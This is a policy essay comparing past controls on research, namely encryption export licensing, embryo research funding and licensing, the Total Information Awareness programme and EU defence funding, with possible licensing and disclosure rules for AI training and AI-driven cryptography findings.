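Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials said he needed an arms-export licence for the program, for a set of instructions in English and for the academic paper that explained the method. After he sued, the department said that he had been free to publish the paper all along.

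In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was a form of expression. Cryptographers use it to explain their ideas "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations", she wrote, as quoted in RCFP's *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*.

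Fletcher then examined the licensing process. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which the rules did not define further. They had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, who had no deadline. A rejected applicant could not ask a court to review the final decision. US law allows the government to require permission before speech only if officials have clear criteria, must decide quickly and face prompt review by a judge. The encryption rules met none of these conditions, so she held that they were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

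The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for operating a computer. According to Internet Library, a collection of internet case summaries, Judge Myron Bright voted with Fletcher but saw merit in that view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's case so that a larger panel could rehear it. The government then changed its rules, and the rehearing did not take place. A district court dismissed what remained of the case in 2003, after government lawyers said they would not enforce the disputed provisions against Bernstein. His earlier victories in the district court still stand, but they do not bind other courts. *Bernstein v. United States Department of States*, an encyclopaedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, calls the district court's 1997 decision the leading one on free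 speech and encryption.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Commerce Department told him that he could export his printed book chapter but would need a licence to export an electronic copy containing the controlled code. In 1998 a district judge ruled against him, reasoning that code is more functional than expressive.

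The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, unanimously reversed that ruling in April 2000. Chief Judge Boyce Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court also said that judges should consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech. It did not decide whether national security did so in this case. Because the export rules had just changed, it sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether Junger could still challenge them.

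Junger is therefore the appeals ruling that still stands, and later courts cite it. The appeals opinion that struck down the licensing system, in Bernstein, is no longer precedent.

### What the rulings leave open for AI

Both men wanted to share source code, so neither court had to consider a law against running a program. Training an AI model consists of running a program on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The First Amendment would protect a chemist's article about a poison much more strongly than it would protect making the poison. A government defending a ban on training would argue that the same distinction applies, and it would have some support from *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 decision by another appeals court. The judges agreed that code is speech but upheld a lower court's order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order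 was aimed at what the program did.

An AI company could argue that a ban on training its models is a ban on speech because the models produce text. It could also argue that the freedom to publish research means little without the freedom to do it. No court has settled either point for AI training. If courts accepted the second argument without limits, it would also protect dangerous experiments with viruses.

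Model weights, the numbers set during training, are a harder case. Fletcher relied on source code being "text intended for human understanding", and nobody can read billions of weights that way. But researchers publish weights so that colleagues can study them. A ban on posting weights would therefore raise a more serious free-speech problem than a ban on training, but a less serious one than a ban on publishing a paper about training.

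Even if a court treated some AI research as speech, the Bernstein opinion would not rule out every licensing requirement. Judge Fletcher objected to officials' unlimited discretion and to the lack of firm deadlines and judicial review. A legislature could write a licensing law without those faults.

### Why the rules changed in 2000

In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review. Anyone could post publicly available source code online after notifying the government. Sales to foreign governments still faced tighter limits, and exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained banned.

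The availability of strong encryption abroad is one explanation, but it was not enough by itself to end the controls. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. Foreign buyers who could not get good encryption from an American company could get it elsewhere, which defeated the purpose of the controls. But this had been true for years while the controls stayed in place. Fletcher noted that the government had even refused to apply its usual exception for software already available from foreign sources.

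Commercial pressure did more to change the policy. American software companies were losing sales to those foreign competitors, and online shopping gave ordinary customers a reason to want strong encryption. More than half the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to relax the controls. The White House announced its new policy in September 1999, while that bill was waiting for a vote.

Litigation also helps explain the new rules, mainly the freedom to post source code. The announcement came four months after Fletcher's ruling, and the government had good reason to avoid another defeat. But a final victory for Bernstein would have freed source code, not the finished programs that companies sold, so commercial pressure better explains the freedom to sell those programs.

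Software companies in the 1990s wanted to sell encryption to as many customers as possible, and cryptographers wanted to publish, so both fought the controls. AI companies might not have the same interest in openness. A company that finds a dangerous weakness with an unreleased AI model may prefer to keep it secret.

### The findings of November and December 2026

In 2026 AI companies made two separate sets of discoveries about cryptography, one published and one withheld.

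The published set of results concerns lattices, the mathematical basis of new codes designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic shared these results on 16 November with several outside cryptographers from a new panel of 21 experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, and published them on 30 November. The panel released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. It found that the new attack fell far short of breaking the current US standards and recommended that organisations continue to adopt them. The panel also asked AI companies to share more of this work, including which systems had withstood their attempts to break them.

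The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets those standards, announced on 3 December that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in the standards (NIST, 2026).

Anthropic decided to publish the work, and outside experts checked it first, much as in ordinary science. Anthropic had done something similar in July with *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described two earlier findings that did not affect any system in use.

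The withheld discoveries affect systems in use. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had privately told them of weaknesses in some current cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards.

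Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly told the US government. The companies did not name any algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact discovery dates. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new standards.

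The security researcher Christopher Soghoian doubts that NIST's assurance covers the withheld findings. He points out that NIST referred only to research that Anthropic had reported, which appears to mean the lattice papers (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026). For the withheld findings, the public must rely on statements from the companies and the agencies they briefed.

### Who decided, and by what right

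The two companies said they made their decision on the withheld findings in "close consultation on what to disclose and when" with the government. The NSA seems to have done more than advise. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. One of these people said Anthropic's pause had begun in October.

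Nobody has publicly identified a law that required this. The government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which does not include a company's private research. Secrecy orders apply only to patent applications, and export controls largely exempt published research.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, instead reminded the companies of their promises in the White House Accord, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). President Trump, who signed the accord in September with the heads of several AI companies, called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary. The steps listed in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) are internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the audits. None of these gives the government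 a say over publication.

According to the public record, the companies stopped because the NSA asked them to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended this on a podcast, saying the government was right to claim the decision about who sees such work and when.

The NSA is now considering firmer rules, Geo News reported. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might get a "first look" at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. A compulsory first look would be close to what Inman wanted in 1979. Under the 1981 compromise, authors could appeal to an outside committee and publish if they still disagreed, but no such protection appears in the reported proposals.

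The NSA is also in a much stronger position than it was under Inman, who needed the cooperation of researchers at many universities, any of whom could publish a paper. In 2026 the agency could pause much of the leading American work by persuading three companies. An informal request is hard to challenge in court, because companies that agree to stay silent have no reason to sue. Bernstein, by contrast, had a written refusal and wanted to publish.

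Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. The history of export controls supports him if the aim is a permanent monopoly. A short delay is easier to defend, because it gives people time to replace weak codes before attackers learn to break them. But Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own weak codes in the first half of 2027, and one of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, Chinese researchers could find the same weaknesses before the companies finish.

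Secrecy also requires a good deal of trust in the NSA, which benefits as an eavesdropper from the weaknesses it is supposed to help fix. The other source said that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and bar them from reading it. The Patent Office tried something similar with Shamir and his colleagues in 1987, but they had already given their lectures.

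## Human embryo research in the United States and Britain

Unlike cryptographers, who need little more than a computer, embryo researchers need embryos, and nearly all of those come from fertility clinics, so governments had something to control. In 1978 an English hospital delivered the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which an egg is fertilised in a laboratory dish. IVF let scientists study living human embryos outside the body, and Britain and the United States argued for years over whether to allow this. Congress restricted what federal money could pay for but left private laboratories alone, while Parliament made it a crime for anyone to do the research without a licence.

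Opponents thought the research wronged the embryo by destroying it, an objection that no safety precaution could address. Few people feared an accident, unlike in Cambridge.

### How the United States stopped paying

Federal rules from 1975 required a national Ethics Advisory Board to review IVF research before the government could fund it. In 1979 the board concluded that research on embryos could be acceptable up to 14 days after fertilisation. The government let the board expire the next year and never appointed another, so no project could get the review it needed. This effectively banned federal funding for IVF research, without a vote, until Congress removed the review requirement in 1993.

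Congress then deliberately restricted funding in January 1996, when two Republican congressmen, Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, added a clause to the budget law for health research. The clause, which Kearl reprints in *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996*, forbids spending federal money to create embryos for research, or on research "in which" embryos are destroyed, discarded or knowingly exposed to more risk than the law allows for a fetus in the womb. The Dickey–Wicker amendment is an appropriations rider, so it expires with each budget, but Congress has kept renewing it. A president who wanted to remove it would have to veto funding for the whole health department.

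In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin took stem cells from human embryos and kept them growing. He used private money and a laboratory separate from his federally funded one. Embryonic stem cells can multiply indefinitely and turn into any type of cell in the body, so one destroyed embryo can supply laboratories around the world for decades. The health department's lawyers concluded in 1999 that the cells were not embryos. On that reading, the government could fund work on them if someone else had paid to destroy the embryo.

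On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic cell research to cell lines that already existed that day, each a stock of cells grown from one embryo. Bush reasoned that those embryos were already dead and that the policy would give nobody a reason to destroy more. Officials counted more than 60 eligible lines, but only about 20 ever became available to researchers. Congress voted twice to relax the policy, and Bush vetoed both bills.

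Bush's policy allowed the NIH to fund research on human embryonic stem cells for the first time, as Furman, Murray and Stern point out in an early version of *Growing Stem Cells*. Even so, people often describe the policy as a ban on federal funding, as ITIF (2012), a technology policy think tank, did.

President Barack Obama revoked the 2001 policy in March 2009. New NIH guidelines accepted any line, old or new, made from a surplus IVF embryo with the donors' consent. But Congress had renewed the rider in the same week as Obama's revocation, and the law firm Epstein Becker Green warned in *Congressional activity on hESC research* that it was still unclear whether federal money could support the research at all.

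### Sherley v. Sebelius

Two adult stem cell researchers, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, took that question to court. They could sue because the new guidelines increased competition for the NIH grants they applied for.

In August 2010 Judge Royce Lamberth froze the funding, including funding that Bush had allowed. Embryonic stem cells are obtained by destroying an embryo, so in his view all work on them was research "in which" an embryo is destroyed. An appeals court suspended his order 17 days later and overturned it in April 2011 by two votes to one. The majority found the rider ambiguous because "research" could mean a whole line of work or a single project, and thought the present tense suited a single project better. Congress had also renewed the rider year after year, knowing how the NIH read it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2013.

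The court deferred to the NIH's interpretation. CMDA, an association of Christian doctors and dentists that opposes the research, complains that the outcome rested on that interpretation and not on what Congress intended. But Congress had a chance every year to change the wording if most members disliked the NIH's reading.

### What private money could still do

Federal law does not prohibit laboratories without federal funding from creating or destroying embryos, although a few states, including South Dakota, forbid research that destroys them. In 2004 Douglas Melton of Harvard announced 17 new embryonic stem cell lines, which he had made with private funds and offered free to other scientists.

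Most biologists, however, depended on federal grants and could not use a microscope bought with one to look at a forbidden cell line. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* describes the burden of raising private money and setting up a second laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who studied how these cells become brain cells, told the magazine, "I'm limiting my effort in this field."

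Congress has since used a budget rider to restrict privately funded work too. Since 2015 the budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has included a clause that forbids the agency to "acknowledge receipt" of an application for a clinical trial involving embryos with deliberate, heritable genetic changes, as quoted by ERLC (2024), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention. Nobody may legally start such a trial without applying to the FDA, so the clause blocks it whoever pays. In 2019 Sanford Bishop, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, left the clause out of his bill, but the full committee put it back. Nita Lowey, the committee's chairwoman, accepted this although she thought the clause "amounted to a blanket denial" whatever the merits of a case, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019).

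The clause works like the missing Ethics Advisory Board: the law requires permission, and the government disables the only body that can give it. The clause does not stop laboratory work that never leads to a pregnancy, and in 2017 a team in Oregon used private money to edit genes in human embryos. But Congress can use the same method to turn any licensing system, including one for AI, into a ban by refusing to fund the office that issues the licences.

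### Putting research to a vote

Supporters of stem-cell research in California responded to Bush's policy by asking voters to fund it. In November 2004, voters passed Proposition 71 with 59% of the vote. It let the state borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research, created an agency to award the grants and added a right to do the research to the state constitution. The plan was to spend about $300 million a year, while the NIH was spending roughly $40 million a year on human embryonic stem cells. When the money ran low in 2020, voters approved another $5.5 billion through Proposition 14, by a much smaller margin.

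| Place and year | Proposal | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2004 | Borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research | 59% |
| Switzerland, 2004 | Allow research on stem cells from surplus embryos, under licence | 66% |
| Missouri, 2006 | Protect research that federal law allows from a state ban | 51% |
| New Jersey, 2007 | Borrow $450 million for stem-cell research | 47% |
| Michigan, 2008 | Let researchers use surplus IVF embryos | 53% |
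| California, 2020 | Borrow another $5.5 billion | 51% |

Only the Swiss vote covered a whole country. In 2001 the Swiss national research fund had paid for a project in Geneva that used imported embryonic stem cells, and it was unclear whether this was legal. Parliament passed a law in 2003 that let scientists take stem cells from surplus IVF embryos up to the seventh day, with official approval and the couple's consent. The law kept an existing ban on making embryos for research. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and on 28 November 2004 two-thirds of voters backed the law. Turnout was a little over a third.

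Because the Swiss law applies to every laboratory in the country, a "no" vote could have denied the research a legal basis nationwide. Rejecting Proposition 71 in California would have saved taxpayers' money but left private laboratories free to continue. The measure also limited later legislators' power over the new agency. The legislature could not amend it at all for the first three years, and after that amendments needed the support of 70% of both houses.

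### What the funding limits did to research

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) tried to measure the effect of the 2001 policy. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing papers that cited the founding discoveries in embryonic stem cells with papers that cited important discoveries in other fields, in the United States and abroad. Simply counting American papers before and after the policy would not have worked, because the field was less than three years old and growing everywhere. For example, if American papers in the comparison fields tripled over some period while those on stem cells only doubled, the shortfall would be a third.

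The actual shortfall was 35 to 40%. Most of it came between 2001 and 2003, and American research then recovered. Furman and colleagues found that scientists at elite American institutions, and those who worked with foreign partners, drove the recovery. California's money cannot have started the recovery, because lawsuits held up the state's bonds and the first grants did not go out until 2006. By 2010, American work on these cells had grown about as fast over the decade as other stem-cell and genetic research. It had also become concentrated in the few states that paid for it.

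The 35 to 40% is measured against a hypothetical America that took up embryonic stem cells as eagerly as it did other new biology, with normal federal support. Federal support for this work was zero in July 2001, before Bush's announcement, so the figure doesn't show that the announcement made things worse. A count of papers also can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of uncertainty, since some scientists probably stayed away because they feared that the rules would tighten.

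The policy has kept federal taxpayers from paying for the destruction of embryos, but it did not stop the destruction, because private donors, states and foreign governments paid instead. With dangerous research, the aim should be to stop the work itself. A funding limit delayed embryo research by about two years, in a field where most laboratories depended on federal grants, and it would delay AI research much less.

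### The Warnock report and the 1990 Act

In 1982 the British government asked Mary Warnock, a philosopher, to lead an inquiry into IVF and embryo research. The Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) recommended allowing embryo research under licence. Three of the sixteen members opposed all research on embryos. Four more opposed creating embryos specially for it, so the committee accepted that practice by only nine votes to seven.

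The committee wanted a new licensing authority, independent of the government and of research institutions. Non-scientists were to be well represented on it, and one of them had to chair it. Researchers would need a separate licence for each project. The authority was to have "no function in relation to the funding of research", the opposite of the American arrangement.

Britain's Parliament nearly banned embryo research in 1985. That February, MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban it, introduced by Enoch Powell, a former minister, but opponents blocked the bill by using up the time available for debate. The vote frightened scientists, who set up a voluntary licensing body that year and spent the next five years explaining to MPs how embryo research might help with infertility and inherited disease. In April 1990 the Commons chose licensed research over a ban by 364 to 193 in a free vote.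 The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November, and its regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), began licensing in 1991.

### How a licence works

The project must serve at least one of eight purposes in the law, such as treating infertility, understanding miscarriage or learning how embryos develop. Outside reviewers then consider whether it needs human embryos, and whether it needs as many as the applicant wants. If they are satisfied, the regulator inspects the laboratory, meets the team and goes through the protocols. A Licence Committee then decides, according to HFEA's *Applying for a research licence*. The committee can refuse the licence or attach conditions. No licence lasts more than four years, and the law requires regular inspections while it is in force, as HFEA's *How we regulate* explains.

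In Britain, one named person is responsible for the work at each centre. Donors must consent to the use of their embryos in a specific project. Anyone who grows an embryo beyond the legal limit can go to prison for up to ten years, according to *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body.

Private laboratories need a licence because the Act's main prohibitions, under the heading *Activities governed by the Act*, begin "No person shall" and do not mention money. A company, a charity and a university all commit the same crime if they create or use an embryo without a licence. This has become more important as fertility medicine has gone private. Patients now pay for 73% of treatment themselves, according to the HFEA's briefing for peers, *House of Lords debate* (2026).

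According to the briefing, the HFEA cannot fine a clinic, so for a serious breach it may have to suspend the clinic's licence and leave its patients without a clinic. Some companies sell fertility services online and send customers to licensed clinics only for the steps that legally require one, and the HFEA cannot regulate the online services.

British law's definition of an embryo has also left gaps. The 1990 Act defined an embryo by fertilisation. In November 2001 a judge ruled that it therefore did not cover cloned embryos, which scientists make without fertilisation, and for a short time cloning a human being was apparently legal in Britain. Parliament passed an emergency ban within three weeks, and higher courts later reversed the ruling. Britain also has no specific law on embryo models, which are structures that scientists grow from stem cells to imitate embryos. Chan (2018), in *How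 and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, notes that even if the 14-day limit applied to these models, they have no "day zero" from which to count.

### Why 14 days?

The Warnock Committee accepted that biology offered no obvious stopping point, because development is continuous and every stage depends on the one before. It still thought the public needed a precise limit, and its witnesses had proposed several. One proposal, based on concern about pain, was to set the limit at the point when the neural tube, the beginning of the brain and spinal cord, starts to close. That happens at 22 or 23 days, and its supporters suggested subtracting a few days to be safe. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form, and the British Medical Association proposed 14.

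The committee based its 14-day limit mainly on the primitive streak, a groove that appears at about 15 days and marks the start of an individual body. Before then, an embryo can still split into twins. The limit also had a practical advantage, which Warnock later explained in a remark quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026): "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records."

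Chan describes the 14-day rule as a compromise between people who disagreed about what an embryo is. They could accept the same limit without settling that question. The limit was also easier to accept because it didn't stop any research scientists could do in 1990, when nobody could keep an embryo alive for close to 14 days.

In 2016, teams at Cambridge University and at Rockefeller University in New York grew human embryos for 12 or 13 days. The British team faced prison if it went past 14 days. No federal law applied to the American team, but it also stopped, citing the 14-day limit that American scientists follow as a guideline.

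### Proposals to extend the limit

The HFEA recommended an extension in 2024, and BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reported its reasons. Scientists know little about the third and fourth weeks of development, when some birth defects and miscarriages probably begin. After 28 days, they can study tissue from terminated pregnancies instead.

On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a slightly longer maximum of 30 days, to give researchers more chance to see the neural tube finish closing. Anyone who wanted to go past 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for the project, and the HFEA would make that limit an enforceable condition of the licence. The council spent 18 months on its review and held a public dialogue with 110 people, who wanted a clear legal limit to remain.

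Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, criticised the proposal in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She argued that the rule had hardly restricted anyone when Parliament adopted it, and that scientists began asking for a change as soon as it might restrict them. She said that the public supports an extension because scientists promise medical benefits, and that scientists have the most to gain. The Christian Institute, a campaign group that opposes all embryo research, called the proposal a "moral outrage".

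Smajdor is right about the timing, but the rule has restricted scientists since 2016, and they have kept to it. When the Nuffield Council reviewed the published research in 2025, it found no study in which scientists had grown a human embryo past 14 days, even in countries that might allow it. A purely symbolic limit would probably not have lasted a decade after scientists had a reason to break it.

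Only Parliament can change the number, and it has no bill to do so. According to HFEA (2026), the chief executive had told the board by July about two planned government bills that mattered to the regulator, one on the health service and one on regulation and growth. Neither was about embryo research.

### Would licensing work for AI training?

Some of the bills in Congress in 2026 would license or ban advanced AI. The HFEA has controlled private embryo research in Britain for 35 years without driving it out of the country, which is encouraging for supporters of licensing, although embryo research is unusually easy to license.

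Very few places work with human embryos. Britain had 107 licensed treatment clinics in 2024/25, according to HFEA's *The Fertility Sector 2024/25* (2025), and the Nuffield Council counted 18 licensed research projects. The regulator made 88 inspections that year. Training the most capable AI models is at least as concentrated, since only a handful of companies can afford it and their data centres are too big to hide. In this respect, AI training looks quite suitable for licensing, but the smaller experiments that lead to better training methods do not, because thousands of researchers can run them on rented chips.

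Embryos are also physical and scarce. Only 12 British clinics recruit donors for research, and patients donated 675 embryos in 2019, down from about 17,000 in 2004. Nobody can copy an embryo, and researchers must destroy each one when the licensed work ends, so an inspector can account for all of them. AI chips are physical and scarce too, but companies also use the same chips to serve customers, so an inspector would need the company's own records to tell which were training a model.

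The trained model is harder still to control, because it is a file that can be copied. If a regulator revoked an AI company's licence after training, the company would still have the model, and so would anyone who had stolen a copy, whereas nothing is left to misuse if the HFEA shuts down an embryo experiment. Stem-cell lines are a closer comparison, since they multiply and scientists can post them abroad. Britain keeps all the lines made from its embryos in a national bank, and researchers must ask a committee before using them. That suits scientists who want to share their cells, but an AI company would be much less willing to deposit its most valuable property with the government.

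AI's closest equivalent to the 14-day limit is a cap on the number of calculations used to train a model. Companies can count these, and an inspector could check the total against the number of chips and the electricity bill. But a 14-day-old embryo is at the same stage of development today as in 1984, while a given amount of computing produces a better model every year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a cap was set, a company could stay within it and train a model that would originally have needed eight times as much computing as the cap allowed. A legislature would have to keep lowering the cap, whereas Parliament has not changed the 14-day limit since 1990.

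Parliament also chose a limit on embryo research that researchers took 26 years to approach. An AI limit strict enough to matter now would stop work that companies are already doing, and they would fight it much harder than embryologists fought a ban on experiments they couldn't yet perform. Companies would resist a limit well above today's models less, but they could reach it within a year or two.

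## Public money for AI research: a cancelled programme and grant conditions

The budget riders on embryo research pushed scientists towards private money. In 2003 Congress used budget riders to cancel a Pentagon AI research programme, but the main parts of the work moved to another government office with a secret budget.

### What Total Information Awareness was meant to do

John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, pitched "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism" to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) five weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006). DARPA, which funds the Pentagon's most experimental research, agreed to pay for it and in January 2002 put him in charge of a new Information Awareness Office.

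He thought terrorists could not avoid leaving records. The September 11 hijackers had taken flying lessons, paid cash for one-way tickets and received money from abroad. Each of these acts was legal, but together they might have looked suspicious. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) explains that the software would search huge numbers of transactions for such patterns and only then identify the people behind them. It would start with records of everybody's visa applications, car rentals and plane tickets, many of them in private companies' databases, whereas an ordinary investigation starts with a suspect.

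The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* lists 16 research projects that the office ran. They included software to recognise people by their faces or walk, translate foreign broadcasts and predict how terrorists would react to American actions. DARPA asked for $137.5 million for them in fiscal 2003. Only $10 million of that was for Total Information Awareness itself, which was meant to join the pieces into one system, so officials and critics could quote very different costs for what sounded like the same programme. Some of the money went to privacy tools that would hide people's identities from analysts and keep a permanent record of every search.

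The programme might have produced too many false alarms to be useful. The Congressional Research Service gave an example with a million records, 5,000 of them belonging to terrorists. If the software caught 30% of the terrorists and wrongly flagged 30% of everyone else, it would produce 1,500 correct alarms and 298,500 false ones, so investigators would have to check 200 people for each terrorist they found. With only 500 terrorists in the database, they would have to check 2,000. The error rates are invented, but the problem is real and gets worse as terrorists get rarer. This is a good argument against using such a system on the public, but a weaker one against the research, which might have lowered the error rates.

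### How it became a scandal

Poindexter first wanted the programme classified, but DARPA kept it public to attract ideas, and he described it in a conference speech in August 2002. Few people outside the technology press noticed until November, when the New York Times columnist William Safire attacked it under the headline "You Are a Suspect". Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency* reprints Safire's warning that every credit-card purchase, prescription and e-mail would go into one government database within weeks. Safire also reminded readers that a jury had convicted Poindexter of felonies in 1990 over the Reagan administration's secret missile sales to Iran. An appeals court later overturned the convictions.

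Safire exaggerated how close the danger was, since DARPA expected to need three to five years to build even a prototype. But intelligence agencies were soon trying the programme's tools on real data over a test network, and military investigators used them to look for links in interrogation reports from Guantánamo Bay.

### The two budget clauses

Congress passed the first clause in February 2003, at the urging of Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon. The text, kept by the privacy group EPIC as *H.J. Res 2 (Public Law 108-7)*, set separate rules for research and use. Research money would stop after 90 days unless the Pentagon, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence sent Congress a report, or the president certified that the report was impracticable and that stopping would endanger national security. The report had to explain the spending on each project, judge whether the system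 would work, and assess its effect on privacy. No agency could use any part of the system, or transfer it to another agency, until Congress passed a law allowing and funding this. The clause exempted military operations abroad and foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not "United States persons".

The Pentagon delivered its report in May and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness. Research continued.

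Then, in late July, the press revealed that Poindexter's office was planning an online market for bets on likely terrorist attacks. Economists knew that such markets can forecast well, but the public was disgusted, and the Pentagon forced Poindexter out within two weeks. The scandal finished off the surveillance programme, although the market had very little to do with surveillance. Wyden said the betting site gave him another reason to end the whole programme, according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003).

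The second clause came in September, in the defence budget for 2004. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) gives the text, which forbade any agency to spend federal money on the programme, its components or "any successor program". The negotiators also ordered DARPA to close Poindexter's office immediately. They let DARPA keep four lines of work that they did not count as part of the programme: one on detecting disease outbreaks, two on war games, and one on translation and speech.

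The same clause exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", as described in a classified annex to the budget, so the public could not see what the money was for. Much as under the first clause, agencies could use these tools only for military operations abroad or for foreign intelligence.

### Did the vote stop the research?

In February 2006 the reporter Shane Harris revealed in *National Journal* that a research office at NSA headquarters had taken over two parts of the programme. The prototype system continued as Basketball, and Genoa II, a set of tools for analysts, became Topsail. PR Watch's *TIA's Different Names, Same Spy Games* puts the two contracts at $19 million and $3.7 million. Some of the same contractors kept working to the same specifications. The test network also continued under another name, and by December 2004 the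 NSA had at least 15 connections to it.

The new sponsor dropped the multimillion-dollar effort to build privacy protections and the permanent record of searches that would have exposed abuse. The National Research Council concluded that Congress had driven the work out of public view, freed it from the earlier legal restrictions and cut off the privacy research. The claim about legal restrictions is slightly overstated, because the new clause kept a similar limit on use. But Congress did lose the detailed public report and the requirement for a specific vote before one agency could pass the tools to another.

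A defender of the vote could say that Congress acted knowingly, since it wrote the exception and members with access to the annex could see what the money was for. The vote also broke up a large programme aimed at ordinary people's records. There is no public proof that the NSA used the surviving tools in its warrantless surveillance of Americans' communications, which had begun separately in 2001. Robert Popp, who had been Poindexter's deputy, told Government Executive only that it was plausible. NSA researchers had tried some of the tools on their own data, but the volume crashed the software.

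Yet even Wyden, who sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, could not get a public answer. At a hearing in early 2006, he asked whether Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. The director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI said they didn't know. General Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA at the time of the move, offered to answer in closed session.

The vote moved the core of the research out of public view and ended much of the work meant to make it safer. The first clause was better because it let the research continue in public, required officials to explain it, and left the main decision until someone wanted to use the system. Congress replaced it after about seven months with a clause that sounded much tougher.

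### A weapons exclusion in the European Defence Fund

The European Union has written a limit on AI research into a funding law in advance. The European Defence Fund pays companies and institutes from different countries to develop military technology together. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 is €9.453 billion, a third of it for research. Article 10 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) bars the fund from supporting the development of "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over choosing and attacking targets in strikes against humans.

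The European Commission's original proposal for the European Defence Fund mentioned lethal autonomous weapons only in its preamble. Parliament added a binding exclusion, which at first covered any such weapon without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets (Turek 2024, *The European Defence Fund*). The final text is narrower in two ways. It applies only to strikes against humans, so the fund can support a weapon that attacks drones. It also requires only the possibility of human control, so a manufacturer could argue that a weapon that normally fires by itself qualifies if an operator can switch it to manual.

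The law also lets the fund pay for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. An obvious example is a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, which a human operator may be too slow to stop.

All 27 member governments voted for the regulation, including some that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. Turek regards this as a precedent for a treaty. It may be a weak one, because those governments gave up very little by voting for the regulation, and any of them can still develop the same weapon with national money.

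### Ethics review in Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe has no comparable ban on a type of AI. Its founding law lists work it will never fund, such as human cloning for reproduction, but the list does not mention AI. Its grants have mostly had to serve civilian purposes, which keeps out weapons. Other AI projects go through an ethics review:

1. Applicants fill in a checklist of ethical issues and write a self-assessment. If they plan to develop or use AI, they must say whether it could discriminate against people, influence human decisions or harm society or the environment, and what they will do about it.
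2. Scientific reviewers rank the proposals on merit. Officials and independent ethics experts then screen those in line for funding.
3. Proposals with serious or complex problems go to a panel for a fuller assessment.
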